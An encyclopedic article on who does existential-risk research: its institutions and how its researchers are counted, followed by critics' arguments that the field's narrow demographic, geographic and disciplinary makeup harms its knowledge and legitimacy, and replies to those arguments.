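# The demographic, geographic and disciplinary makeup of existential-risk research

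## The field, its institutions and how its members are counted

Existential-risk research is the study of how humanity could die out or collapse without ever recovering, and how to prevent this. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, volcanic super-eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field took shape under that name in the early 2000s and is still small. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, counted about 10 documents using the field's main terms in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023.

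The makeup of existential-risk research is itself a subject of dispute. Critics say that white men in a few British and American places do most of the work, that many of them trained in philosophy or technical subjects, and that the field therefore asks narrow questions and overlooks some dangers. Others reply that the disciplines its researchers come from have a similar makeup, or that the soundness of an argument about extinction doesn't depend on who makes it. Both sides cite percentages, but these are hard to interpret without knowing who was counted, because "the field" can mean a few dozen people or a few thousand.

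### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, sorted risks by scope (whether they affect one person, a local group or everyone) and by intensity (whether those affected can recover). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. Genocide is local and "terminal", meaning that it destroys its victims or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His main historical example is all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, does not meet his definition because humanity's long-run potential would survive it.

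Global catastrophic risk is a wider idea than existential risk, covering death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not extinction follows. A volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun and ruined harvests around the world would be a global catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. Jehn and colleagues treat existential risk as the most extreme case of global catastrophic risk.

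The narrower term has no sharp boundary, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever estimates the risk. What counts as losing humanity's potential depends on what one hopes humanity will do. Jehn and colleagues call the usual definition "ambiguous and ideologically idiosyncratic", but find that scholars mostly agree that extinction, permanent global collapse and a dystopian world regime that never ends all qualify. Bostrom also made risk depend on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the outcome out at the time.

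### The institutions

Before the term "existential risk" came into use, atomic scientists, Bertrand Russell and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament warned the public about human extinction in the years after 1945. The people who turned this concern into a research field in the 2000s came from outside these groups. Many, including Bostrom, had direct ties to transhumanism, a movement to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds through science.

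Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The closing statement on its website lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among the disciplines it drew on. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history, written by one of the institute's own researchers, who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He writes that the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years. In 2008 it produced the edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and held a conference on the same subject, which he considers a milestone in building an academic community. AI became a main subject from about 2011. Funding grew after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and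 fund the most effective ways of doing good), gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

The Future of Humanity Institute then shrank quickly. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but his account is the institute's side of the dispute. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, calls it one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world".

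Cambridge's equivalent, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates from 2012. By its own account it had three founders: the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, and Price then approached the Oxford institute about applying for grants together. The Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the Cambridge centre's founding executive director. The centre has outlasted the older Oxford institute, and in May 2026 the University of Cambridge was introducing S.M. Amadae as its new director.

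Two smaller organisations matter more than their size suggests. Seth Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. David Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has an address in Colorado and studies how people could eat after a catastrophe that blocked sunlight or destroyed infrastructure. Baum and Denkenberger have published more documents on these risks than anyone else in the literature that Jehn and colleagues reviewed.

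A different strand, concerned almost wholly with AI, grew up around San Francisco Bay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which is not part of a university, has worked since the 2000s on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, are also in Berkeley, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers in San Francisco. The strands have always overlapped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Berkeley institute, spoke at Oxford's 2008 conference, and LessWrong, an online forum central to the Bay Area scene, grew out of a group blog that the Oxford institute started in 2006.

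### Four overlapping populations

The share of "the field" that is female, American or trained in philosophy depends on which of four groups is counted: people who publish papers on existential risk, staff of the dedicated institutes, AI safety researchers, or the effective altruism community. Some people belong to several of these groups. Toby Ord, for example, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), one of the field's best-known books, and helped to start effective altruism. But most people in any one group do not belong to all the others.

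Some authors have made a career of studying human extinction, while others are climate researchers or public-health scholars who use the term "existential risk" in a single article. Many in the second group have no connection with effective altruism or with an institute in Oxford or Cambridge.

Institutes have few staff, and some are administrators who do not publish. In an institute of 40 people, each person is 2.5% of the staff, so a handful of departures can change its profile within a year. Any 2019 headcount of Oxford's institute describes an organisation that no longer exists. Published author data cannot easily replace a staff list, because the catalogue that Jehn and colleagues used mostly records an author's university and not the institute inside it.

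AI safety researchers often work in companies or non-profits and post their results on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kirchner and others, who tried to collect AI alignment research from many sources and found only a small fraction of it in ordinary academic outlets. A count of journal authors therefore leaves out a large part of this group.

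The effective altruism community is broader still, and most of its members are not researchers. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 18.5% of respondents gave research, including work on global poverty and animal welfare, as their main career strategy for doing good, and 15% gave earning money to donate. In the 2020 survey, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, 51% rated some long-term cause (existential risk, AI, biosecurity, nuclear war or the long-run future in general) at least as highly as any other cause. So perhaps half of the people in these surveys would not put the subject matter of existential-risk research at the top of their list. In 2024 men were more likely than women to choose a research career, so the survey's overall share of men probably understates the share among its researchers.

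A fifth group, outside the other four, studies global catastrophes but seldom uses the field's terms. It includes scientists at the University of Helsinki who model worldwide food shocks and climate modellers who simulate the aftermath of nuclear war. Counting them changes the answers to many questions about the field's composition. Here, existential-risk research means work that explicitly studies existential and global catastrophic risks.

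### Counting authors: the OpenAlex review

The best evidence on who writes the field's literature is the 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues, the first systematic attempt to map it. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. The search returned 3,437 documents, many of them irrelevant, such as articles that use "existential risk" to describe one patient's illness or the fate of a single industry.

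The team sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, a method that treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A widely cited reference is weak evidence of similarity, so each shared reference counts for one divided by the number of times the whole set cites it. A shared book that 200 documents cite adds 1/200 to the link between two papers, while a report that only those two cite adds 1/2. Software then grouped the documents into clusters. The team dropped tiny clusters and the roughly half of the documents that had too little in common with the main body to be placed, though they looked through that half by hand and discussed a small selection of it separately. They read titles and abstracts to decide which of the remaining clusters were about global catastrophe, rejected eight by majority vote and later three more, and ended with 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

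The team inferred gender by running authors' first names through a program called gender-guesser, and took location from the affiliations listed in OpenAlex. They found that most authors are men and that most work in the United States or the United Kingdom.

A search for two English phrases misses work in other languages unless it has an English abstract or uses the English term, which probably inflates the share of English-speaking countries by an unknown amount. Researchers are counted by where they work, not where they come from, so a Brazilian at Oxford counts as British. The gender program allows only for men and women. Jehn and colleagues accept that it may misjudge individuals but think the totals are still reliable. This is reasonable if the program mistakes men for women about as often as the reverse and handles names from every country about equally well. If it fails more often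 on names from some regions, the totals will better reflect researchers with names from other regions. The method cannot estimate race, age, class or education.

The set also leaves out work outside academic publishing, including much technical AI safety research and many posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some papers are missing because their authors had no reason to mention the broader idea behind them. For example, one of the reviewers' own studies, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, uses neither search phrase.

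All the reviewers had previous experience in the field, several work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters or at the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy paid for the study. Their experience helps them tell relevant clusters from irrelevant ones, but it also means that insiders decided what counts as part of the field. There is little sign that they flattered the field when describing its composition, and they call the gender imbalance a major problem. They have published their data and code, so anyone who would draw the boundary differently can rerun the analysis.

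### Counting effective altruists: the community survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, runs the Effective Altruism Survey. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents and covered gender, race, age, employment, universities attended, politics and career plans. It provides much information that author records cannot, especially on race and age. It describes a young, mostly white and mostly male community.

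The survey's respondents selected themselves by following a link from a newsletter, a forum, a local group or a friend, and there is no register of effective altruists to check them against. The survey team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. The number of people who answered the question on gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, so a shift of two or three percentage points between those years could reflect a change in the community or a change in who replied.

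The 2020 edition of the survey gives some idea of how much recruitment affects the results, because Rethink Priorities broke them down by how respondents arrived. Men made up 71% of the whole sample, but 59% of those who followed a shared link and 84% of those who came from LessWrong and a related Reddit forum. The share living in the United States varied more, from 22% of those who came through local groups to 65% of those from LessWrong and the Reddit forum. Age hardly varied. Rethink Priorities regards these ranges as wider than the real uncertainty, since no plausible error would make the whole community resemble one website's readers. Respondents who did not want to be contacted about future surveys were 60% men, against about 74% of the rest. If they resemble the people who never answer, the survey somewhat overstates the male share of the community. That is a guess, since nobody has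 observed the non-respondents, and the data are six years old.

### Demographic, geographic and disciplinary sameness

Complaints about the field's uniformity conflate three things that can vary separately: demographics (the researchers' gender, race, age, class and nationality), geography (where they work) and discipline (what they trained in and which methods they know). A Kenyan philosopher who moves to Oxford widens the field's mix of nationalities but not its geographic or disciplinary range. Disciplines can also vary while location does not. From 2018, the Oxford institute funded doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, all at one university.

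The evidence on demographics, geography and discipline is uneven. Both the author review and the survey cover gender, and their results can be compared, though they describe different people. Only the survey covers race and age, and researchers are a minority of its respondents. The author data are better for geography, since they at least concern people who publish on the subject. Disciplinary background is the hardest to establish from either source. The review groups papers into ten clusters by topic, and a paper in the AI cluster may be the work of a computer scientist, a lawyer or a moral philosopher. Counting philosophers would require other records, such as authors' degrees or departments.

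## The case that a narrow field misses risks and speaks for too few

The main critics of the makeup of existential-risk research were working in the field when they wrote. Later critiques cite *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), written when Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority), but their criticism of the field's makeup does not depend on that objection.

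Their paper makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first, about knowledge, is that a field of similar people will overlook dangers that a more varied field would notice. The second, about legitimacy, is that people who claim to act for all humanity should not come from one small part of it, even if their conclusions are right. Proof that the field had overlooked nothing would refute only the first argument.

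### The argument about knowledge

The argument about knowledge rests on four claims, and evidence could support or undermine each of them separately:

1. Existential-risk research is unusually uniform.
2. People's backgrounds affect which questions and risks seem important to them.
3. The field has in fact overlooked things for this reason.
4. Bringing in more varied people would help.

*Doing EA Better* (ConcernedEAs, 2023) makes the claim of uniformity most bluntly. About ten effective altruists wrote it, most of whom work on existential risk, and they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and grants. They describe the typical effective altruist as a white man aged 20 to 40 who grew up in a well-off North American or Western European household. He is a utilitarian with centrist politics and a degree in analytic philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics from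 an elite British or American university. This is a caricature, and it describes the whole movement, not only its researchers.

Cremer and Kemp say the field is uniform, to varying degrees, in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and professional background. They concede that many academic disciplines are also unrepresentative of humanity, and single out only professional background as a special problem for existential-risk research. In their view, the field needs many disciplines, but analytic moral philosophers, who study ethics through precise definitions and close argument, dominate the top of it.

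If the field looks much like an ordinary philosophy or computer science department, then it is not *unusually* uniform by gender or race, and the complaint applies to universities in general. The argument about knowledge would still hold in a weaker form, since a group can overlook things even if other fields are just as uniform.

Critics also say the field is geographically narrow. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed the field for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council. They found no institution in Asia or Africa that focuses explicitly on these risks, "leaving a gap in current perspectives". An African institute that studies famine or epidemics under those names would not count. Sundaram and Mani are more positive than Cremer and Kemp about the range of disciplines, although they work at the Cambridge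 centre where Kemp wrote his critique. Following an earlier history of the field, they say that philosophers led the work of the 2000s and that a much wider range of disciplines has since joined them.

### Why background might matter more here than elsewhere

Nobody has observed a human extinction, so researchers have to imagine how one might happen, and they can't correct their preconceptions by experiment as a chemist can. Cremer and Kemp argue that judgments of risk that depend so much on speculation will partly reflect the preferences, biases and imagination of the people making them. They think this explains why the field gives AI priority over climate change, for which there is far more data. Researchers can describe a complete scenario in which AI kills everyone, and nobody can yet rule it out, whereas climate change contributes to catastrophe in messier ways, through failed harvests,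 migration or war.

Cremer and Kemp also noticed a pattern in the literature of 2021. Researchers on biological risks were often willing to recommend stopping dangerous experiments, while prominent books on existential risk recommended research to make AI safe and seldom considered halting its development. One possible reason they suggest is that bans seem more feasible in biology. Another is that advanced AI, unlike virus experiments, is central to the future that many of these writers hope for. They do not test either explanation.

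The closest the critics come to data on background and belief is a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Of its 760 respondents, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey describes who joined one association, but it does not show that being young and male led them to its ideas, or that existential-risk researchers formed their views in the same way.

A story in *We Have to Include Everyone* (Wells-Jensen and Beard, 2023) illustrates how a group can overlook useful knowledge. Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, visited a high-school theatre class where teams improvised a scene about being in a living room with a blind companion when a fire starts. In every scene, someone rescued the blind character. But in a real fire, the lights may fail and smoke may make eyesight useless, so the person used to moving around without it would be the best guide. None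 of the students thought of this, although Wells-Jensen had just been talking to them about inclusion. She and SJ Beard, a partially sighted researcher at the Cambridge centre, believe that planners for global catastrophes make the same mistake. Their view is close to standpoint epistemology, which holds that social position affects what people can know and that marginalised people can have insights others lack.

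The story illustrates the kind of error the critics have in mind. The students had enough information about fires and reasoned about them adequately, but they never considered that the blind character might lead. Because they were teenagers with three minutes to prepare, the story can't establish how professional researchers think.

### What the critics believe the field has overlooked

Wells-Jensen and Beard use disability as their example. They start from rules of thumb that a natural disaster injures about three people for each one it kills, and a war about nine. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, three injuries per death would leave a third of the survivors injured, and nine per death would leave all of them injured. The real ratios vary a great deal, as Wells-Jensen and Beard acknowledge, but even the lower ratio would mean that a huge number of the people who rebuild had new impairments.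 Plans that treat disabled people only as a burden on the able-bodied would leave out much of the workforce.

They also blame researchers' neglect of the subject on the exclusion of disabled people from the field. Of all these critics, they claim most clearly that the field's makeup caused an omission. Their evidence is that the neglect and the exclusion coincide, which is suggestive, but a busy young field also neglects many subjects for other reasons.

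Climate scientists and disaster researchers divide risk into the hazard itself, such as a storm; the number of people exposed; their vulnerability; and the dangers created by the response. Cremer and Kemp argue that most books on existential risk look mainly at hazards. One of their examples is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which concentrates on volcanic super-eruptions, although a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it disabled infrastructure on which much of the world depends. Another example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which might look safe enough alone. But if a nuclear war destroyed the equipment, the warming that the particles had been masking would arrive all at once. A list of separate hazards would miss this danger, which comes from two of them interacting.

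This omission, if it is one, has a disciplinary explanation, since philosophers and computer scientists were less likely than disaster researchers to know the methods of disaster research. That doesn't support the idea that more women or more Africans with the same training would have noticed. The field also had alternatives, such as the framework built on vulnerability and exposure that Liu, Lauta and Maas proposed in 2018. But Cremer and Kemp found in May 2021 that it had 24 citations, while Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 between them. They call the comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's papers had been out for eight and nineteen years. Still, it suggests that the field had more trouble adopting unfamiliar ideas than producing them.

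Jones (2023) argues in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* that the field leaves out global justice and so misunderstands how catastrophes arise. The title refers to two scenarios that fill much of the literature, in which a scientist causes a disaster by accident or a terrorist causes one on purpose. Climate change fits neither scenario. Jones examined how five works on global risk describe it and found that none discusses who is responsible. They tend to treat it as the sum of small choices by everyone in the world, or as damage that people cause together without intending it.

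The figures Jones gives do not fit this picture of shared responsibility. Between 1751 and 2017 the United States emitted about 25% of all carbon dioxide, and the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%. India, Africa and South America emitted about 3% each. From 1990 to 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people accounted for 52% of emissions and the poorest half for 7%. The countries most vulnerable to climate change are mostly among those that contributed least to it.

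Jones sees this as a practical matter as well as a moral one. If climate change is a failure of coordination, the remedy is for all countries to cut emissions together, but if some countries caused most of it and others lack the money to respond, then debt, patents and investment treaties are also part of the problem. By 2018, developing countries were spending on average more than 10% of government revenue on debt repayments, and a few as much as 70%, which left less for sea walls or solar power. Rich governments, above all the United States, pressed all countries to cut emissions without offering poorer ones help, and Jones blames this for three decades of deadlock. Jones expects negotiations over newer dangers to stall in the same way if researchers ignore who gains and who loses.

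Jones calls the omission "likely unintentional" and does not attribute it to who the researchers are. The chapter therefore supports the claim that the field has overlooked something, but does not explain why.

ConcernedEAs cite the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who remarked that hardly anyone connected with FTX's own charitable fund foresaw the danger to the fund, and who therefore doubted their ability to foresee dangers to humanity. But one entrant in an effective altruist essay contest had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, and the essay won nothing. The community paid little attention to the warning, which points to deference and dependence on donors at least as much as to similar backgrounds.

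The critics have the least evidence for the third of the four claims, that uniformity caused the omissions. To establish it, they would need to show that people from other backgrounds, given similar time and money to study the same dangers, notice what the field has missed.

### How more varied people might help

Cremer and Kemp base their claim that diversity is beneficial on mathematical and computer models by Hong and Page, in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperform uniform groups of individually better ones. Wells-Jensen and Beard instead identify areas where disabled people could contribute, including forecasting. Many forecasting methods combine several people's judgments, and they work only if those people bring different perspectives. Wells-Jensen and Beard also suspect that living in a world designed for others teaches the humility and adaptability that good forecasters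 have, though as far as they know nobody has tested this.

Disabled people's experience is also relevant to space settlement, which some people in the field regard as insurance against a disaster on Earth. A blind astronaut would not be further hindered if a spacecraft's lighting failed, and controls that a blind person can work by touch are quicker for everyone. The same experience is relevant to the ethics of enhancing human bodies. Disabled people have reason to notice what such projects could destroy, because enhancement would probably remove their own differences first.

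Wells-Jensen and Beard also make a simpler argument, that barriers harm the field by keeping capable people out, even if background has no effect on ideas. If talent exists in every group, a field that recruits from only a few groups wastes most of it. They mention Alan Turing, who told radio listeners in 1951 that machines might one day surpass humans at thinking, and that this was a real if remote danger. Within months the police had discovered that he was in a relationship with a man, which began the events that led to his death in 1954.

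Recruitment alone may achieve little, however, if newcomers must already agree with the people who hire them. ConcernedEAs contend that employers and funders in effective altruism prefer inexperienced people who share the movement's outlook to outside experts who don't. Recruits chosen this way, wherever they come from, would change the field's demographics more than its ideas. ConcernedEAs also cite research on group intelligence to argue that variety helps only where people feel able to speak and others listen. They claim that several senior figures tried to stop the publication of *Democratising Risk*, largely for fear of offending funders, and that Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. These are serious accusations from anonymous writers. If they are accurate, a more varied field would still need funders who tolerate disagreement.

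### Spreading bets under uncertainty

The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023) makes a version of the argument about knowledge that does not depend on the field having overlooked anything in the past. Eighteen people signed it after a joint workshop held by the Oxford and Cambridge centres in May 2023. Gideon Futerman, then at Oxford, was its main author. The signatories, who do not all endorse every point, include Anders Sandberg, the historian of the Oxford institute, and Florian Ulrich Jehn, who led the review of the field's literature.

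The signatories argue that the evidence on many existential risks is so sparse that researchers could reasonably start from several different assumptions, and no one can show which is best. Backing a single approach is therefore a gamble, so it is more sensible to fund several. The signatories add that researchers need creativity when they are still unsure which questions to ask, and that creativity thrives better in plural communities than in uniform ones. They support this with a 2019 paper by Adrian Currie and provide no test of their own.

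The argument holds only if different people bring different approaches and the evidence is as thin as the signatories believe. The argument is weaker for asteroid impacts, whose frequency astronomers can estimate, than for AI systems that nobody has built. The benefits must also outweigh the drawbacks, which the signatories acknowledge. A plural field would take time and money to build, its most influential members would have to give up some power, and there would be more conflict and slower agreement on priorities. If one approach is much better than the rest, some money will go to worse ones because nobody knew beforehand which was best.

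Some of their reasons concern action more than knowledge. They argue that much of the work of reducing risk is political, so a field with a broader membership can build broader coalitions. They also think that justice may require a plurality of ethical views, which is close to the argument about legitimacy.

### The argument about legitimacy

Cremer and Kemp use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. They consider existential-risk research "decidedly elitist" in this sense. It is also elitist in the everyday sense, because its centres cluster around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund much of it. By their count in December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on AI risk, though not all of that work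 concerned existential risk. Some donors also advised the institutions they funded.

Governments make the decisions, but Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers in the field seek influence and have gained it. Their argument is stronger the more influence the field has. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risks, Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was British prime minister, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has passed the field's advice to the British government. These examples show that the field has access to governments, but not that any government changed a policy as a result.

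Cremer and Kemp accept that the popularity of a moral view has no bearing on its truth, but they argue that representation matters because choosing which risks to run is partly a choice between values, which expertise cannot settle. They take an example from Bostrom, who considered what the world should do if it discovered a technology that let almost anyone destroy civilisation. He suggested that survival might require constant surveillance, with every citizen wearing cameras and microphones that officials could monitor. Some people would accept this for the sake of safety, while others would rather live with the danger or would want to ban the technology first. Two experts who agreed on every probability could still disagree about this, and Cremer and Kemp believe that the people who would be monitored should decide.

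The argument about legitimacy holds only if the field is unrepresentative of humanity, it has real influence over decisions that affect everyone, and people are entitled to a say in such decisions. Comparisons with philosophy departments are irrelevant to this argument, since a field could match the average philosophy department and still be very different from the world's population. The argument also doesn't depend on whether background affects what researchers notice, whether they have overlooked anything, or whether a different group would do better.

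The demand for legitimacy also calls for different remedies from the demand for better research. Hiring more Brazilians in Oxford would not give Brazil a voice, because nobody in Brazil would have chosen them. Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field, but they also want citizens' assemblies, surveys on the futures people prefer, and policy recommendations that wait for the approval of ordinary citizens. Putting every proposal through such assemblies would largely satisfy the demand for legitimacy even if the researchers were all alike, but it would do little for the quality of their research. A more varied field would improve the research, but would still lack legitimacy if it advised ministers in private.

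Cremer and Kemp also argue for public control on grounds of safety. They say voters are unlikely to approve measures that could kill or oppress them, and they cite research suggesting that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars. Evidence about results could overturn this argument, but the claim that people are entitled to a say does not depend on their choosing well. The book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) opens with a sharper accusation, that the dominant approach in the field matches the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. ConcernedEAs mention legitimacy only in passing, but they add that the poor of the Global South, who have hardly any part in the decisions, would be the ones to suffer in almost any catastrophe.

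### Which kind of breadth comes first

Critics who consider the field too narrow disagree about what it lacks. Cremer and Kemp give priority to cognitive diversity, meaning variety in how people frame problems, what they know and which methods they use. They regard demographic variety as one way to get it. The signatories of the pluralism statement start with neglected disciplines, among them political science, anthropology, archaeology, sociology and peace studies. They then ask for more variety in geography, class, culture, gender, race and ability, especially from outside the United States and Northern Europe. The signatories themselves reflect the field's narrowness, since seven of the 18 gave an affiliation at Oxford or Cambridge.

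Wells-Jensen and Beard value experience over credentials. They suggest that the best experts on adapting to climate change may live in the Arctic, in the tropics or on small islands, and that prisoners or people in war zones may know most about the harms of new technologies. A sociologist from an elite American university would broaden the field in the pluralism statement's sense but would add little of the experience Wells-Jensen and Beard have in mind.

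ConcernedEAs want variety on nearly every dimension, but there is disagreement about what counts as variety. They include being neurodivergent, a term that covers conditions such as autism and ADHD, in their description of the typical effective altruist, and see it as another mark of sameness. Wells-Jensen and Beard treat neurodivergence as a form of diversity from which the field may already be benefiting. They cite an informal readers' survey from a blog popular with existential-risk researchers, which found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, anxiety and depression. Both views can be right, because a trait that is rare in the general population can be common in one community. Measuring the field's diversity therefore requires first choosing which differences matter.

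Jones asks researchers to change what they study. The field's existing members could make much of this change themselves by reading more political economy and by asking who causes each risk and who it harms.

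## The case that composition matters less than critics say

Cremer announced *Democratising Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post that drew more than 300 comments. Those comments contain many of the arguments against the critics, usually as quick replies. Few commenters defended uniformity for its own sake. The disagreements were about whether it is unusual, whether it distorts the field's ideas, and whether the benefits of widening the field would outweigh the drawbacks.

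### Judging claims on their merits

An argument's soundness does not depend on who makes it. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. If an Oxford philosopher argues that engineered pathogens are more dangerous than asteroids, whether he is right depends on the evidence about pathogens and asteroids, not on his race or sex. Cremer and Kemp appealed to the same rule on their own behalf in their post, asking readers to accept that "it doesn't matter who said it, but instead that it was said".

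One commenter, who had written a doctoral thesis on democracy, applied this rule to groups. Cremer and Kemp had objected that an unrepresentative minority champions the field's dominant outlook. The commenter replied that majorities have often been badly wrong about morality, and asked whether Benjamin Lay, an early campaigner against slavery, or the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet because most people of their time disagreed with them. David Manheim, who defended much of the paper in the thread, answered that a small, unrepresentative group should find out how similar groups went wrong in the past. The commenter accepted this, but thought that disagreeing with most experts would be a much worse sign than disagreeing with most people. Many of the field's questions may not have a majority view, since few people have a settled opinion on, for example,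 how likely an engineered pandemic is to end civilisation.

This position is compatible with all four of the critics' claims about knowledge, because it concerns only what follows from them. It is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger from AI because white men worry about it. But the critics' main complaint is that nobody has made certain arguments, and a reader can't find a missing argument by checking the published ones. A careful reader could confirm everything Ord writes about super-eruptions without ever thinking about smaller eruptions.

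Defenders of the field also consider origins when they judge its opponents. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter gave little weight to a critic they thought hostile, arguing that readers rightly distrust studies that tobacco companies paid for, even when an honest person passes them on, because the companies may have selected the evidence. By the same reasoning, readers may ask how researchers in a field that depends on a few donors chose which risks to write about. Knowing where an argument came from helps a reader decide how hard to look for what it leaves out, though it doesn't refute the argument.

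The dispute over Bostrom's paper on surveillance raised a similar issue. His defenders complained that Cremer and Kemp had misrepresented a conditional argument. Bostrom wrote that extreme policing would be one of the few ways out if technology made the devastation of civilisation very likely. He was unsure whether that was so, and he discussed at length how despots could abuse such powers. Cremer replied that readers' impressions mattered more than Bostrom's intentions, because he had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a magazine and in interviews. The defenders are right about what Bostrom wrote, and a critic should answer the argument he made. Cremer's reply concerns the paper's likely effects, which cannot be judged from its logic alone.

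### Recruitment from uniform disciplines

Existential-risk research draws many of its people from analytic philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, which have more men than women. Even if it hired fairly from these disciplines, it would still be mostly male, and the imbalance would have arisen in schools and universities before anyone applied for a job. People who argue this way deny the critics' first claim, that the field is unusually uniform.

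The commenter with the thesis on democracy drew a comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The commenter wrote that its authors are also disproportionately white, Western, male and highly educated, and asked whether Cremer and Kemp would replace it with an assembly of ordinary citizens. Others objected that the panel has hundreds of authors from around the world and works by consensus among countries. The first commenter conceded that the case was less clear-cut than they had thought, but maintained that white men had a disproportionate influence on the reports because most climate scientists and economists are white men. The comparison only partly supports the defence, since the panel has recruited authors from many countries despite drawing on disciplines whose membership is skewed.

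Explaining how the field became uniform also doesn't remove any blind spots that uniformity causes. The field has some choice about where it recruits, and people who study famine, war and collapse need not hire philosophers before agronomists or historians. The Centre for Effective Altruism warns in *CEA's Stance on Diversity and Inclusion* (2019) that a group's long absence can become permanent, because newcomers conclude that the movement is not for people like them. The centre, which supports the movement's local groups and runs conferences, reported that 46% of its staff in 2022 were women, a much higher share than in surveys of the movement. This is weak evidence about research jobs, which need different skills, but it suggests that an organisation can recruit around the movement without reproducing its gender balance.

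### Variety of ideas

Some defenders argue that variety of ideas and methods improves research, and that demographic variety is a poor way to get it. A Nigerian woman and a British man who took the same doctorate in economics may share more assumptions about risk than two British men would if one studied famines and the other logic. If so, a field that wants new methods should hire people who know them. On this view, training affects what researchers notice, but gender and nationality have little effect of their own. Cremer and Kemp also put cognitive diversity first, so the disagreement is mostly about how good a proxy demographic variety is for it.

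Demographic background is probably a poor proxy for general opinions and a better one for knowledge that comes from experience. For example, no degree course teaches what a blind person knows about leaving a dark building. Demographic variety also matters more if background determines which subjects people study, because hiring by method would then bring in some of it anyway.

A bolder defence is that the field already has a wide range of ideas. Several people who read drafts of *Democratising Risk* told Cremer and Kemp so, and some comments in the thread support them. A researcher who had come to the field from patient safety and public health wrote that extinction seemed to be the limiting case of ordinary risk, and that longtermism and transhumanism had never appealed to them much. Another commenter said that many longtermists, themselves included, care chiefly about preventing suffering.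 A third pointed out that the field's leading thinkers were the first to publish on a well-known problem with their method of weighing outcomes, in which a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh everything else. These individual cases show that dissent exists, but not that it attracts much money or attention.

According to Cremer and Kemp, people who called the community cognitively diverse then tried to stop the publication of their paper. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had sought out as likely sceptics. They wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Some commenters gave other reasons for the hostility. One called the paper poorly argued because it covered too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it.

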